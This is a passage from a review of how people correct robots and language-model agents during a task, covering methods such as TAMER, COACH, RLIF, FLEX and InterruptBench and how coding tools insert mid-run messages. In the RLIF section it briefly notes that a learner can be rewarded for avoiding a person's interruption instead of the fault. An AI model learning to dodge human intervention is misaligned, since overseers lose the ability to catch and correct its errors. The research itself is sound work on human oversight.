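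Choosing the best of several generated movements works with many kinds of policy, but the methods above that reshape a movement during generation require a policy that generates movements by removing noise. For policies that generate actions one token at a time, *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) instead uses the user's input as the first tokens of the movement and has the policy complete the rest.

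### Action-Sketcher: editing the robot's own drawing

So far the instructor has drawn and the robot has responded. Tan, Co and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sketcher*, reverse the order by having the robot draw what it intends to do before it moves. Their model, built on the VLA π0, works in a loop:

1. It reviews the scene and the finished steps, then writes down the next sub-task, such as moving the teapot to a cup.
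2. It outputs coordinates for boxes around objects, points to touch or aim at, and arrows for movement or rotation.
3. Software draws these marks on the camera image.
4. The model takes in the marked image and generates the movement.

The instructor can pause after the third step and move a box or redraw an arrow. The edit changes the model's input, so it changes the command rather than the action. Someone can also edit a workable drawing to have the job done differently. People can edit a software agent's planned steps in a similar way.

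This stage is a good place to intervene, since Tan and colleagues attribute 61 per cent of the system's failures to inaccurate drawings and only 19 per cent to the movements. When a person made small edits, the share of sub-tasks completed rose from 52.0 to 75.0 per cent for tidying a table, from 27.6 to 44.0 per cent for pouring tea, and from 67.0 to 85.5 per cent for picking and placing objects. These figures don't fit the paper's description of the corrected performance as near-perfect, especially for pouring tea. The first two tasks also had only ten attempts per model in the standard evaluation.

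Training had linked this style of drawing to movement, with small random errors added so the model could handle imprecise marks. That link may not transfer well to other styles. In Qian and colleagues' test, Action-Sketcher was the best model overall but completed only 30.4 per cent of tasks from geometric marks that it had not drawn itself.

### RoboPocket: correcting a robot that isn't there

*RoboPocket* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an instructor correct a robot's policy without using the robot. The instructor holds a phone attached to a gripper shaped like the robot's. The phone sends its camera view to a server running the current policy, which returns the path the robot would take. Within 150 milliseconds, the phone shows this path in augmented reality as a row of coins laid over the scene. The tilt of each coin shows how the gripper would turn.

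If the coins lead to the cup, the instructor can follow them. If they stop two centimetres short, the instructor moves the handheld gripper the right way and the phone records a corrective demonstration. The instructor can also press a button at any time to request a new prediction and look for places where the policy would go wrong.

Each correction goes straight to a training server, which fine-tunes the policy while the person keeps working. Half of every training batch comes from the original demonstrations and half from the new corrections. The training server sends updated weights to the prediction server every 100 training steps, so within minutes the coins show what the policy has learned.

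The equal mix lets the policy adapt quickly without forgetting its earlier training, but it gives the first corrections great influence. With 100 original demonstrations and 50 corrections of similar length, each correction counts twice as much as a demonstration. A single correction counts 100 times as much, so a careless first one could distort the policy until later corrections reduce its weight.

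Fang and colleagues compared RoboPocket with DAgger on a physical robot in a block-sorting task. Each policy started from 100 demonstrations, received 50 corrections and then had 20 trials on the robot. RoboPocket scored 0.91 out of 1, against 0.88 for DAgger with continual updates and 0.80 for DAgger without them. The gap between the first two scores is small for 20 trials. The difference in time is clearer, since each correction took 55.7 seconds with the phone and 91.5 seconds with the robot.

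Across four tasks, RoboPocket needed as little as half the data that ordinary demonstrations required for similar performance. Seeing what the policy is about to do also seems to improve corrections. In towel folding, corrections that an expert recorded after watching videos of failures lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.50, while corrections made with live predictions raised it to 0.88.

The system also lets people in different places improve one policy. Four users each recorded 12 block-sorting corrections in their own rooms, and the policy's score in one difficult room rose from 0.52 to 0.81. When all 48 corrections were recorded in that room instead, the score there was 0.86, but the score in the other three rooms was 0.87 rather than 0.93.

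The method only approximates DAgger because a person moves the gripper and may not reach the states the robot would. Fang and colleagues therefore do not claim DAgger's theoretical guarantees.

### Before the movement or during it

Correcting a plan before the robot moves prevents damage, but someone has to check every plan, including the good ones. Tan and colleagues report that a review takes three to five seconds per sub-task. Their table-tidying task has 16 sub-tasks, so checking them all would take 48 to 80 seconds, on top of the several seconds the model needs for each drawing. With RoboPrompt, the instructor acts only after seeing a fault, but has to watch throughout and draw the correction in time.

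The studies that measured time favour working without a moving robot. In Mehta and colleagues' user study, people produced about 20 drawings in the time it took to give 10 physical demonstrations, and they preferred drawing. With RoboPocket, actively looking for weak spots cut the time per useful correction from 75.7 to 39.1 seconds, with similar policy scores. However, these figures measure how fast people can produce training data, not how fast they can rescue a task that is going wrong.

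Newcomers seem able to use both RoboPrompt and RoboPocket. After a five-minute introduction, six first-time RoboPrompt users made about as much progress on the bread task as experienced users, but they intervened more often because they were slower to anticipate failures. Ten people with varying experience tried RoboPocket after a ten-minute warm-up, and seven rated the projected path "very helpful" for finding faults. Fang and colleagues didn't test whether policies trained on newcomers' corrections work as well as those trained on experts'. Wang and colleagues left a user study to future work.

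Some faults appear only during the movement. The coins can show that the gripper will stop short of the cup, but not that the cup will slip out of it, because a predicted path doesn't include force or friction. An instructor watching the real arm can see the slip but can't use a flat drawing to tell the arm to grip harder.

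## How does a machine work out what a correction meant?

A robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a table, and the instructor pushes the arm away from a laptop. The push may mean that the arm should avoid this laptop, keep coffee away from all electronics, or move more slowly. The arm senses much the same force in each case, but if a phone is lying in the laptop's place the next day, the right behaviour depends on which of these the instructor meant.

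Some methods do not infer what a correction meant. CorrectVLA turns a sentence into an offset without inferring a goal, and behaviour cloning copies the corrected movement. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) point out in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* that most methods treat a correction either as a new demonstration or as a preference for the corrected movement over the original. Both leave out the person's decision to step in at that moment. Other methods treat the input as a verdict on the machine's behaviour, as a penalty or as evidence about the goal. All of them rely on assumptions about how people behave, some of which have turned out to be wrong.

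### Approval and disapproval

The simplest input is a signal that means "good" or "bad". Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built a system called TAMER, in which a trainer watches a program act and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. TAMER learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's signal for action a in situation s, and the program always takes the action with the highest prediction. When the trainer gives a signal h, TAMER adjusts the function in proportion to the error:

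error = h − Ĥ(s, a)

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards that an action will bring in the future. TAMER uses only the immediate signal, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered the later consequences. If the trainer presses nothing, the function stays the same, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

A key press also refers to something that happened a moment earlier, so TAMER spreads the credit over recent actions. In one test task, Mountain Car, a simulated car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer was responding to something 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. An action that ends just as the trainer presses the key gets no credit. The one before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each.

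TAMER learned quickly from ordinary people. Nine trainers taught it Tetris, and by the third game it cleared about 66 lines on average, while the published learning methods in the comparison had cleared five or fewer at that stage. But one of those methods scored far higher after 3,000 games of practice, clearing more than 586,000 lines per game. In Mountain Car, the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the 15 who had one.

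### Why praise fades

TAMER works best if people give the same signal for the same action every time. Knox and Stone suspected that people don't, because trainers probably raise their standards as the learner improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*.

Online participants had to train the dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided the green squares. They rated every step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise and treats), but the researchers had fixed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds, some participants saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, some an "alright" dog that took a safe detour, and some a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

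The first step of that round was the same for everyone, but its ratings averaged 9.8 among people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 among those whose dog had been alright and −10.8 among those whose dog had been good. People were therefore judging the step partly by what the dog had done before.

Earlier studies also found that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves. Tiredness could explain that pattern but not the dog results, because all participants had trained for the same number of rounds.

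Fading praise can make TAMER abandon a correct action, a fault that MacGlashan and colleagues reproduced on a small wheeled robot. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They first taught it to stay still for the ball with many rapid rewards, then to drive forward for the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward.

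The reward was positive but smaller than TAMER had predicted. Suppose the prediction was 10 for staying and 6 for driving forward. A reward of 1 gives an error of 1 − 10 = −9. If TAMER corrects half of the error at once, the prediction for staying falls to 5.5, and driving forward becomes the better choice. A trainer who praises good behaviour a little less each time can therefore make TAMER unlearn it.

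MacGlashan and colleagues' alternative, COACH, treats the signal as a comparison with the learner's current behaviour. Reinforcement learning has a standard quantity for this, the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward to expect if the learner takes action a now and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the total to expect if it follows that policy from the start. Suppose the route through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour has an advantage of 6 for a dog that always crosses the green squares and −4 for a dog that always takes the best route. Its advantage is 0 for a dog that always takes the detour, so praise fades once the dog has adopted a behaviour.

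The ratings fit this only partly. People whose dog had taken the detour all along should have rated its first step at about 0, but they gave it −18.3. They seem to have compared the dog's behavior with the goal they had been given as well as with its past behavior.

COACH applies the trainer's signal f directly to the weights θ of the policy π:

Δθ = α f ∇ log π(a | s)

Here α sets the size of the change, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes action a more likely. Any positive signal, however small, strengthens the action, and giving no signal changes nothing. The trainer can therefore stop praising a behaviour without undoing it.

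The wheeled robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER, it learned only the three simplest and tended to forget earlier lessons. One of the researchers did all the training, so this comparison shows little about ordinary users. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can end up with poor behaviour even when the trainer's signal equals the advantage. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges for this and two other kinds of feedback.

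Neither system can determine what the push at the laptop meant. A "bad" signal applies to whatever the arm was doing at that moment, so the reason could be the arm's speed, its position or the nearby objects.

### Stepping in as a penalty

A takeover also shows that the person has decided the robot should not continue. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses only this decision as the reward, giving −1 to the step just before a person intervenes and 0 to every other step. Reinforcement learning then trains the robot to behave in ways that lead to as few interventions as possible.

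RLIF's advantage over copying is clearest when the person intervenes badly. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a policy that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment. With RLIF, the policy learns to avoid the actions that made the braking necessary, so the person has to recognise a mistake but doesn't have to correct it well.

RLIF assumes that people are more likely to step in when the robot has chosen a bad action. Luo and colleagues built this assumption into most of their tests by using simulated experts. Each expert compared the robot's action with its own. If its own was better by more than a set margin, it intervened about 95 per cent of the time; otherwise, it intervened about 5 per cent. These experts could judge actions much better than they could perform them.

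The table shows the results with the weakest expert for each task. A score of 100 matches a good reference policy. Behaviour cloning was trained without corrections.

| Simulated task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF, interventions at random | HG-DAgger | DAgger | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 8.9 | 54.1 |
| Walking on two legs | About 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 | 44.5 |
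| Hopping on one leg | About 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 | 19.5 | 64.8 |

RLIF far exceeded the experts it learned from. HG-DAgger and DAgger, which copy the expert's actions, did worse than behaviour cloning, which used no corrections. RLIF lost much of its lead when interventions came at random times, so their timing carried information. Performance also fell when the researchers made the expert a worse judge.

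One expert used a hand-held controller to supervise a real robot arm on two tasks. The robot learned to insert a peg with 1.5 millimetres of tolerance in six rounds, which took 20 minutes including resets, and then succeeded every time. It learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds and then succeeded 95 per cent of the time. These results show that the expert's timing was good enough for two tasks in which failure was obvious.

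Ordinary people may time their interventions less reliably, as the *Q-OIL* study suggested. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work in which people intervened sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot seemed more competent. RLIF would then penalise good actions just as the robot was improving. RLIF can also reward a learner for avoiding the interruption instead of the fault.

After several pushes near the laptop, RLIF would probably keep the arm away from that part of the table. If someone then moved the laptop, the arm's behaviour would depend on how its network generalised, because the penalty contains no information about why the person pushed the arm.

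### A push as evidence about the goal

A robot can draw more from a push if it plans its movements from a weighted list of features. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, score a path ξ as

R(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ)

where θ holds the weights and Φ(ξ) lists the path's feature values, such as its distance from a laptop. The robot follows the path with the highest score. Inferring such weights from a person's behaviour is a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

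When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends the rest of its planned path ξ_R smoothly in the direction of the push. It treats the result, ξ_H, as the path the person wanted. The method assumes that people are roughly rational, so they are more likely to make pushes that improve the path without much effort. From this assumption, Bajcsy and colleagues derive a simple update:

θ_new = θ + α [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

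Suppose the robot has two features, its average distance from the laptop and the length of its path, and α is 0.02. At first, the robot gives no weight to distance from the laptop and favors short paths.

| | Distance from laptop | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 20 cm | 50 cm |
| Path after the push | 30 cm | 53 cm |
| Difference | 10 | 3 |
| Weight before | 0 | −0.50 |
| Weight after | 0 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 | −0.50 + 0.02 × 3 = −0.44 |

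With the old weights, the planned path scores −25 and the pushed path −26.5, so the robot would return to its plan as soon as the person let go. With the new weights, the planned path scores 4 − 22 = −18 and the pushed path 6 − 23.3 = −17.3. The pushed path now scores higher, so the robot plans the rest of the movement to stay further from the laptop.

The push has also made the robot slightly more tolerant of long paths, which the person may not have wanted. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) reduces such side effects by having the robot change one weight at a time, for the feature the person most probably meant to change. This is usually the feature that the push changed most. In the example, the path-length weight would stay at −0.50, and the pushed path would still score higher, at −20.5 against −21.

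Bajcsy and colleagues had ten people correct a robot arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. They compared their learning method with a standard controller, which lets people push the arm but then returns it to its original path. With the learning method, people pushed for less time and with less force, and the arm followed the desired path more closely. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 with the learning method and 1.7 with the standard controller. They did not find the learning robot any easier to predict.

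The researchers made the inference easy. For each task, they gave the robot just two features, its speed and the one the participant had to correct. Participants also saw the desired path before they started, and all of them had technical backgrounds.

The method handles the third meaning of the push, "move more slowly", particularly poorly. The robot interprets a push as a request for a path with a different shape, so it may take a wider route at the same speed. Bajcsy and colleagues say that preferences about timing would need a different way of working out what the person intended.

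The moment a push begins also gives evidence about the goal. Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict when people would correct a robot, then used it in reverse to estimate the goal from when a person intervened. This helped the robot guess the goal early, from where the person took hold of the gripper and which way they first moved it. The timing added little once the robot knew where the person had let go.

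### When the right feature is missing

The update rule can change only the weights of features the robot already has. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot arm away from their body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also brings the arm a little closer to the table, and it has a feature for that. The robot therefore learns to stay close to the table, which the person then has to correct as well.

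A robot that considers many possible weights and tracks its uncertainty can make the same mistake, because it calculates which of its explanations is most likely without checking whether any of them is good.

Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to check whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change that the robot noticed. Someone who wants the arm closer to the table will push it straight down. If they push mostly sideways and the arm drops slightly, they probably wanted something else. The robot calculates the smallest push u* that would have changed its features by the same amount and compares it with the actual push u:

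β̂ = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, which is seven for an arm with seven joints. Suppose the actual push has a squared size of 10. If the smallest sufficient push has a squared size of 9, β̂ is 7/2 = 3.5, and the explanation is plausible. If a push of squared size 1 would have been enough, β̂ is 7/18 (about 0.4), and the person was probably correcting something the robot doesn't know about.

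The robot then discounts the update:

θ_new = θ + α w [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

The factor w is the estimated probability that the push concerned a known feature. If w is 0.1, the robot makes a tenth of the usual change. To link β̂ to this probability, the researchers recorded pushes from 12 people who had been told which feature to correct.

In a second study, 12 people corrected an arm on four tasks. In two of these, the robot lacked the feature that the person had to correct. Discounting brought the robot significantly closer to the desired behaviour on those two tasks and made no significant difference on the others. Participants also reported less unintended learning, but they didn't feel that the robot completed the tasks better or understood them better. This is unsurprising, because discounting only stops the robot from learning the wrong lesson. It doesn't teach the right one, so the person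 still has to push the arm away every time.

The check can also fail. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) later extended the idea to full demonstrations in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, and acknowledged that a robot with the wrong features may still explain an input fairly well. It then mistakes the remaining mismatch for slight clumsiness on the person's part. For example, if a bowl stands next to the laptop, an efficient push away from the laptop is also an efficient push away from the bowl. A robot with a feature only for bowls would confidently learn to avoid bowls. More features make such accidental explanations more likely, and only further corrections in varied situations can expose them.

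### Supplying the feature in words

A person can name the missing feature much more easily than they can convey it by pushing. FLEX, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, uses a language model to edit the robot's list of features after each typed correction. Suppose that the robot carries coffee with a feature for its distance from a wooden bowl, and the user types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX makes up to three changes, in this order:

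1. **Add:** The language model decides whether the existing features cover the correction. If they don't, it names a new one, distance from the laptop, and writes the code to calculate it.
2. **Generalise:** It infers the purpose behind the sentence and widens features to match, so that distance from the laptop becomes distance from electronics.
3. **Mask:** It checks each feature in turn and removes those that don't matter, such as distance from the bowl.

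The sentence determines only which features the robot considers. The robot still learns their weights from demonstrations, so FLEX needs both kinds of input.

The researchers compared FLEX with three alternatives, all using the language model GPT-4o. ALGAE only adds features. MFE starts with a long list and removes what seems irrelevant. USF has the model rewrite the whole list in one step. The first tests used a simple grid world, with corrections such as "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The table gives the average reward, where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst.

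| Method | Needs a new feature | Needs a wider feature | Needs a feature removed | Needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| MFE | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| USF | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Generalising caused the other methods the most trouble. USF used the same language model as FLEX but scored only 0.64 on the simplest case, so FLEX's splitting of the edit into separate steps evidently helped. In separate tests of 105 trials each, the individual steps still had error rates of 8.6 per cent for adding, 5.7 per cent for generalising and 3.8 per cent for masking.

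The researchers then simulated a robot arm through five corrections in a row, changing the objects on the table each time. FLEX learned the intended goal after one or two corrections and kept doing well. The other methods got worse as corrections accumulated, because they added irrelevant features and fitted each new scene too closely.

Twelve people, five of them with little or no experience of robots, then typed their own corrections for FLEX, ALGAE and MFE. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences. Between FLEX and MFE, only the difference in understanding was significant. Participants watched only a simulated arm, because some of the other methods produced erratic movements that could have been dangerous. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a physical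 arm, and FLEX learned the intended goals by the end of each sequence.

FLEX does not use any part of a sentence that concerns degree. If a person says "Stay even further away from the laptop", the robot already has the relevant feature, so it does not change how far away it stays. A push conveys degree well, but words can convey it too. Kwon and colleagues mention QuickLAP, a method that extracts from a sentence both the relevant features and the direction in which their weights should change.

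FLEX still has to guess whether a correction refers to "this laptop" or "all electronics". It relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but can fail for personal or unusual ones. The researchers assigned only broad preferences in their user study, so widening the feature was always right in the end. If someone cares only about one borrowed laptop, the robot might also start taking long detours around an old calculator.

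## How do people redirect a software agent in the middle of a task?

A software agent built on a language model can take a correction as an ordinary typed message and, like FLEX, relies on the model's common sense to interpret it. Timing is a bigger problem, because the message may arrive while a command is still running, or after the agent has changed several files and sent an email based on the old instructions.

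### Where a message can enter

A coding agent works in a loop. In each model step, the language model processes the conversation so far and outputs a tool call, such as a request to read a file or run a command. The surrounding software carries out the call and adds the result to the conversation before the next model step. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer. A turn is everything between the user's request and that answer. *KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes an open-source assistant that runs this loop with tools for shell commands, files and web browsing.

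The model reads new text only at the start of a model step. If the user stops the run, the agent waits for new instructions, and half-finished work stays as it is. If the software queues the user's message until the turn ends, the agent first completes the turn, including any work the message would have prevented. If the software inserts the message before the next model step, the agent can change course and keep its progress.

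An inserted message is still delayed, much like a correction to a robot that is executing a chunk of actions. A tool call that is already running finishes first, so a message sent at the start of a ten-minute test waits ten minutes. The model can also request several calls in one step. OpenClaw's *Queue steering* describes a runtime that executes the whole batch before it checks for new messages.

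### What current tools do

Sen considers KISS Sorcar's approach broader than that of other tools because it inserts any message the user sends, at any time. The cloud version of GitHub's Copilot accepts follow-up prompts, but it misses comments that users add to an assigned issue until the work reaches a pull request, when people review the proposed change. Aider picks up instructions that the user writes as comments in the source code. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, pauses at chosen tool calls so that a person can approve, edit or reject them. Sen compares only features and doesn't test how well the agents respond.

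Insertion now appears to be common, based on the makers' documentation. The table draws on Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, GitHub's *Steering and queueing*, OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, Replit's *Message queue* and Kiro's *Queue steering*. The information on the Enter key in Codex comes from Vaughan's *Mid-Turn Steering in Codex CLI* (2026), and the information on Cursor comes from a reply in the forum thread *Cursor's queued message doesn't work well with Codex models*.

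| Tool | Message sent during a run | Other options |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Reaches the model when the current tool calls finish | Ctrl+Enter sends it sooner; Esc interrupts the turn |
| Codex CLI | Enter inserts it into the current turn | Tab saves it for the next turn |
| Copilot SDK, for developers | Waits for the next turn by default | "Immediate" mode inserts it before the next model step |
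| Cursor | Waits for the end of the turn if queued | Cmd+Enter or Ctrl+Enter sends it at once |
| Replit Agent | Goes into the current turn by default | A setting makes it wait |
| Kiro | In steer mode, enters at the next safe point | Queue mode; Ctrl+C or Esc to cancel and redirect |

"Queue" means different things in different tools. A queued message in Claude Code can still affect the current turn, while one in Cursor arrives only after the turn ends. The command-line version of GitHub Copilot has no separate queue and treats every message sent during a run as steering.

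Sending an agent a message immediately doesn't necessarily stop what it is doing. If Claude Code is running a shell command, Ctrl+Enter moves the command to the background, where it continues while the model processes the message, so this key won't halt a harmful command. A typed "stop" also depends on the model complying, whereas a stop key acts on the software around the model.

GitHub advises developers who use its SDK to queue most messages and insert only short corrections. It warns that several insertions in quick succession can make the agent's work worse, and suggests aborting the turn when the user wants a major change of direction. If an inserted message arrives too late for the current turn, it starts the next one.

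### A new constraint after three edits

Suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy the login code of an online shop. The agent has edited three files, changed the live database and emailed partner companies when the developer adds, "The old phone app must keep working." That app expects a field called `user_name`, which the agent has renamed.

| What the agent has done | What should happen now |
|---|---|
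| File 1: moved the password check into its own function | Keep it |
| File 2: renamed `user_name` to `username` in the data sent to phones | Undo the removal of the old name and send both |
| File 3: wrote a test that looks only for `username` | Rewrite the test to check both names, then run it again |
| Renamed the matching column in the live database | Reverse it with a second change; logins that failed in the meantime remain failed |
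| Emailed partners about the new name | Send a correction; the first email can't be unsent |

Whether the agent should keep a piece of work depends on what that work relied on. *Apodex 1.1* (Apodex Team, 2026) describes an agent system that keeps results unaffected by a message and invalidates those that depended on something the message changed. By that rule, the agent would keep the password function and invalidate the test, although the developer mentioned neither. An agent that carried on from the new message could miss that the test is no longer valid, while one that started again would throw away the password function and might email the partners twice.

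Stopping the agent prevents further steps but doesn't undo earlier ones, so the edited files, the renamed column and the sent email stay as they are. KISS Sorcar makes the files easier to restore by running each task on its own branch, a separate line of changes that the user can merge or discard. But discarding the branch would also remove the correct password function, and it wouldn't reverse the database change or the email. To prevent effects like those, the user has to correct the agent before the tool call, so an approval pause such as LangGraph's is most useful for such calls.

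### Additions, revisions and retractions

The agent in the example has to notice which earlier work the new message affects. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can adapt this way on websites, where their clicks and typing have lasting effects. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, uses 165 tasks on five kinds of site, including a shop, a forum and a map.

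A language model rewrote each task as an opening request and a later message. The message supplies a missing requirement (an addition), corrects a mistake (a revision), or withdraws a detail (a retraction). Together, the request and message mean the same as the original task, so the original answer still applies. The researchers checked by hand that the agent needed each message to get that answer.

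For each task, the agent first worked on the opening request to the end. The researchers then replayed that attempt, inserted the message 60 per cent of the way through and let the agent continue. They measured success within k further actions as

SR(k) = (1/N) Σ 1[τ_i ≤ k]

where N is the number of tasks and τ_i is the number of actions that the agent needed after the message to complete task i. The term in brackets counts as 1 if τ_i is at most k and as 0 otherwise.

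The table gives the results for additions. The baseline is a run in which the agent never received the message but still had to meet the final request.

| Model | Success without the message | Success with the message | Average extra output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% | 138 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% | 671 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% | 1,699 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% | 186 |
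| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% | 38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% | 89 |

All six models used the new information, but only Opus completed more than half of the tasks. When a request was revised, most models had a success rate close to zero if they never received the correction, because they pursued the wrong request. With the correction, Opus passed 50 per cent within about 15 actions. Retractions mattered less because agents often succeeded without them, and the message mainly helped them finish sooner.

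Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the message. If an agent is still struggling after that, another correction may therefore help more than waiting.

The messages changed the number of actions by less than one on average, so the agents were generally not starting again. They mostly generated more text while planning. Haiku produced 44 per cent more output, and it added the most text on tasks that it failed with or without the message. In a few cases, an agent succeeded without the message but failed with it. This happened to Sonnet on four tasks, where it took about 22 more actions on average.

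The baseline shows that the messages helped, but not how much the interruption itself reduced the agents' success. Measuring that would require a comparison with agents that had the complete request from the start. The models date from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher.

### When the question changes during a search

The harm an interruption can do is clearer in research agents that search for answers. *STEERSEARCH* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) splits questions that require several linked facts into a series. For example, a user asks which team Louis Dunbar played for and, while the agent is working, asks how many countries that team has played in. The agent has to remember that the team is the Harlem Globetrotters but stop trying to answer the first question.

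Models trained with an earlier method, Search-R1, often failed to make this switch. They searched for the right evidence about the new question and then answered the old one. Thakur and colleagues call this answer-target anchoring. Search-R1 trains models on questions that stay the same, so the models never have to switch to a new question during training.

The researchers' alternative, SteerSearch, uses reinforcement learning on searches in which new questions arrive at varying times. If the model answers an earlier question too soon, the training software removes that answer but keeps the evidence. An optional extra reward compares the model's reasoning h after the interruption with the request before it, n, and the updated request, p:

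Δ = sim(h, p) − sim(h, n)

Here sim measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The reward is positive when the reasoning is closer to the updated request than to the old one.

The table shows the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over four sets of questions.

| Model and training | Full question at the start | Question changed during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Search-R1 | 33.9% | 11.1% |
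| Qwen2.5-3B, SteerSearch | 36.1% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SteerSearch with extra reward | 33.9% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, Search-R1 | 41.5% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, SteerSearch | 42.3% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, SteerSearch with extra reward | 42.8% | 45.1% |

The older model lost two-thirds of its accuracy when the question changed, and training recovered nearly all of the loss. The newer model lost only about five points before training. The extra reward helped the older model considerably but the newer one very little.

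Some scores are higher when the question changes, probably because a user who splits up a question has already done part of the planning. The comparison may therefore underestimate how much an interruption hurts performance. The follow-up questions also build on the earlier ones, so success here is weak evidence that an agent can handle requests that contradict or withdraw earlier instructions.

### Training for different kinds of message

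The Apodex Team trained its agents on many kinds of interruption other than follow-up questions: clarifications, corrected facts, new files, changes of priority or method, limits on tools or budget, and commands to pause, resume or cancel. The training data also includes progress queries, changes of language or format, and unrelated side questions. These interruptions call for different responses. The agent should answer a progress query briefly while it continues working, but a corrected fact may invalidate some of its results.

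In Apodex 1.1, a lead agent divides the work among subagents and records it on a task board. Each entry lists an objective, its dependencies and any results so far. When the user changes the method, the lead agent updates the relevant entries, invalidates whatever depended on them and notifies the affected subagents. If a message changes the goal or the conditions for accepting the result, the software starts a new task but carries over the work that is still valid. The shop developer's demand about the old app would be a message of this kind.

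This training addresses a weakness of plain insertion, which adds every message to the conversation in the same way and leaves the model to work out the consequences. Apodex's main results cover finished work in fields such as finance and science, so they don't measure how much the interruption training helped.

### Editing one step instead of rewriting the prompt

Users who correct an agent through chat have to describe the faulty step in words. Pista, the Excel agent in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), lets them correct the step directly. It pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. The user sees a short explanation, the formula and the affected cells, and can type a correction for that step alone. If later steps depend on the corrected calculation, Pista regenerates them and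 keeps the old version for comparison.

An ordinary agent returns a finished spreadsheet. If a total is wrong, the user has to trace the error to its cause and rewrite the prompt, and the agent may then redo steps that were right the first time.

In an early trial with eight people, everyone found it useful to correct a single step, but five were reluctant to do it because they couldn't predict what would change in later steps. They also couldn't compare alternatives or go back, so Pista now saves versions that let users do both. Participants found very small steps tedious and very large ones hard to check, so Pista groups minor operations together.

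Sixteen people then used both Pista and a comparison agent of equal capability. Sabouri and colleagues report that active involvement affected both the task's results and people's understanding of it. Participants caught errors that the researchers think a final review would have missed, and felt that they had helped create the result. However, people can feel this way about a spreadsheet that still contains errors, and someone has to be present each time the agent pauses.

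Watching every step is impractical when an agent runs for hours. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a dashboard that separates an agent's reasoning, commands and files so that people can find faults faster. In a test with eight people, participants answered questions about recorded runs in 90 seconds on average, compared with 145 seconds using a standard dashboard. Their accuracy was 93 per cent, compared with 80 per cent. Users who find a fault can redirect the current turn with a message, or edit the task description, which the agent reviews when the turn ends.

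Zhao and colleagues tested corrections from another language model but haven't yet tested live human steering. The correcting model compared the agent's unfinished work with the task and listed what was missing. One such check raised a small agent's completion rate from 44 to 78 per cent and a larger one's from 92 to 98 per cent. The scoring program checked only whether the required files existed, so the gain reflects completeness more than quality.

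### Corrections that outlast the session

An instruction typed during one session usually has no effect on the next. To make it last, a user can write it in an instruction file in the project, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. Some agents also save their own notes. Both methods change later behavior without altering the model's weights, as do systems that store a robot's corrections as text.

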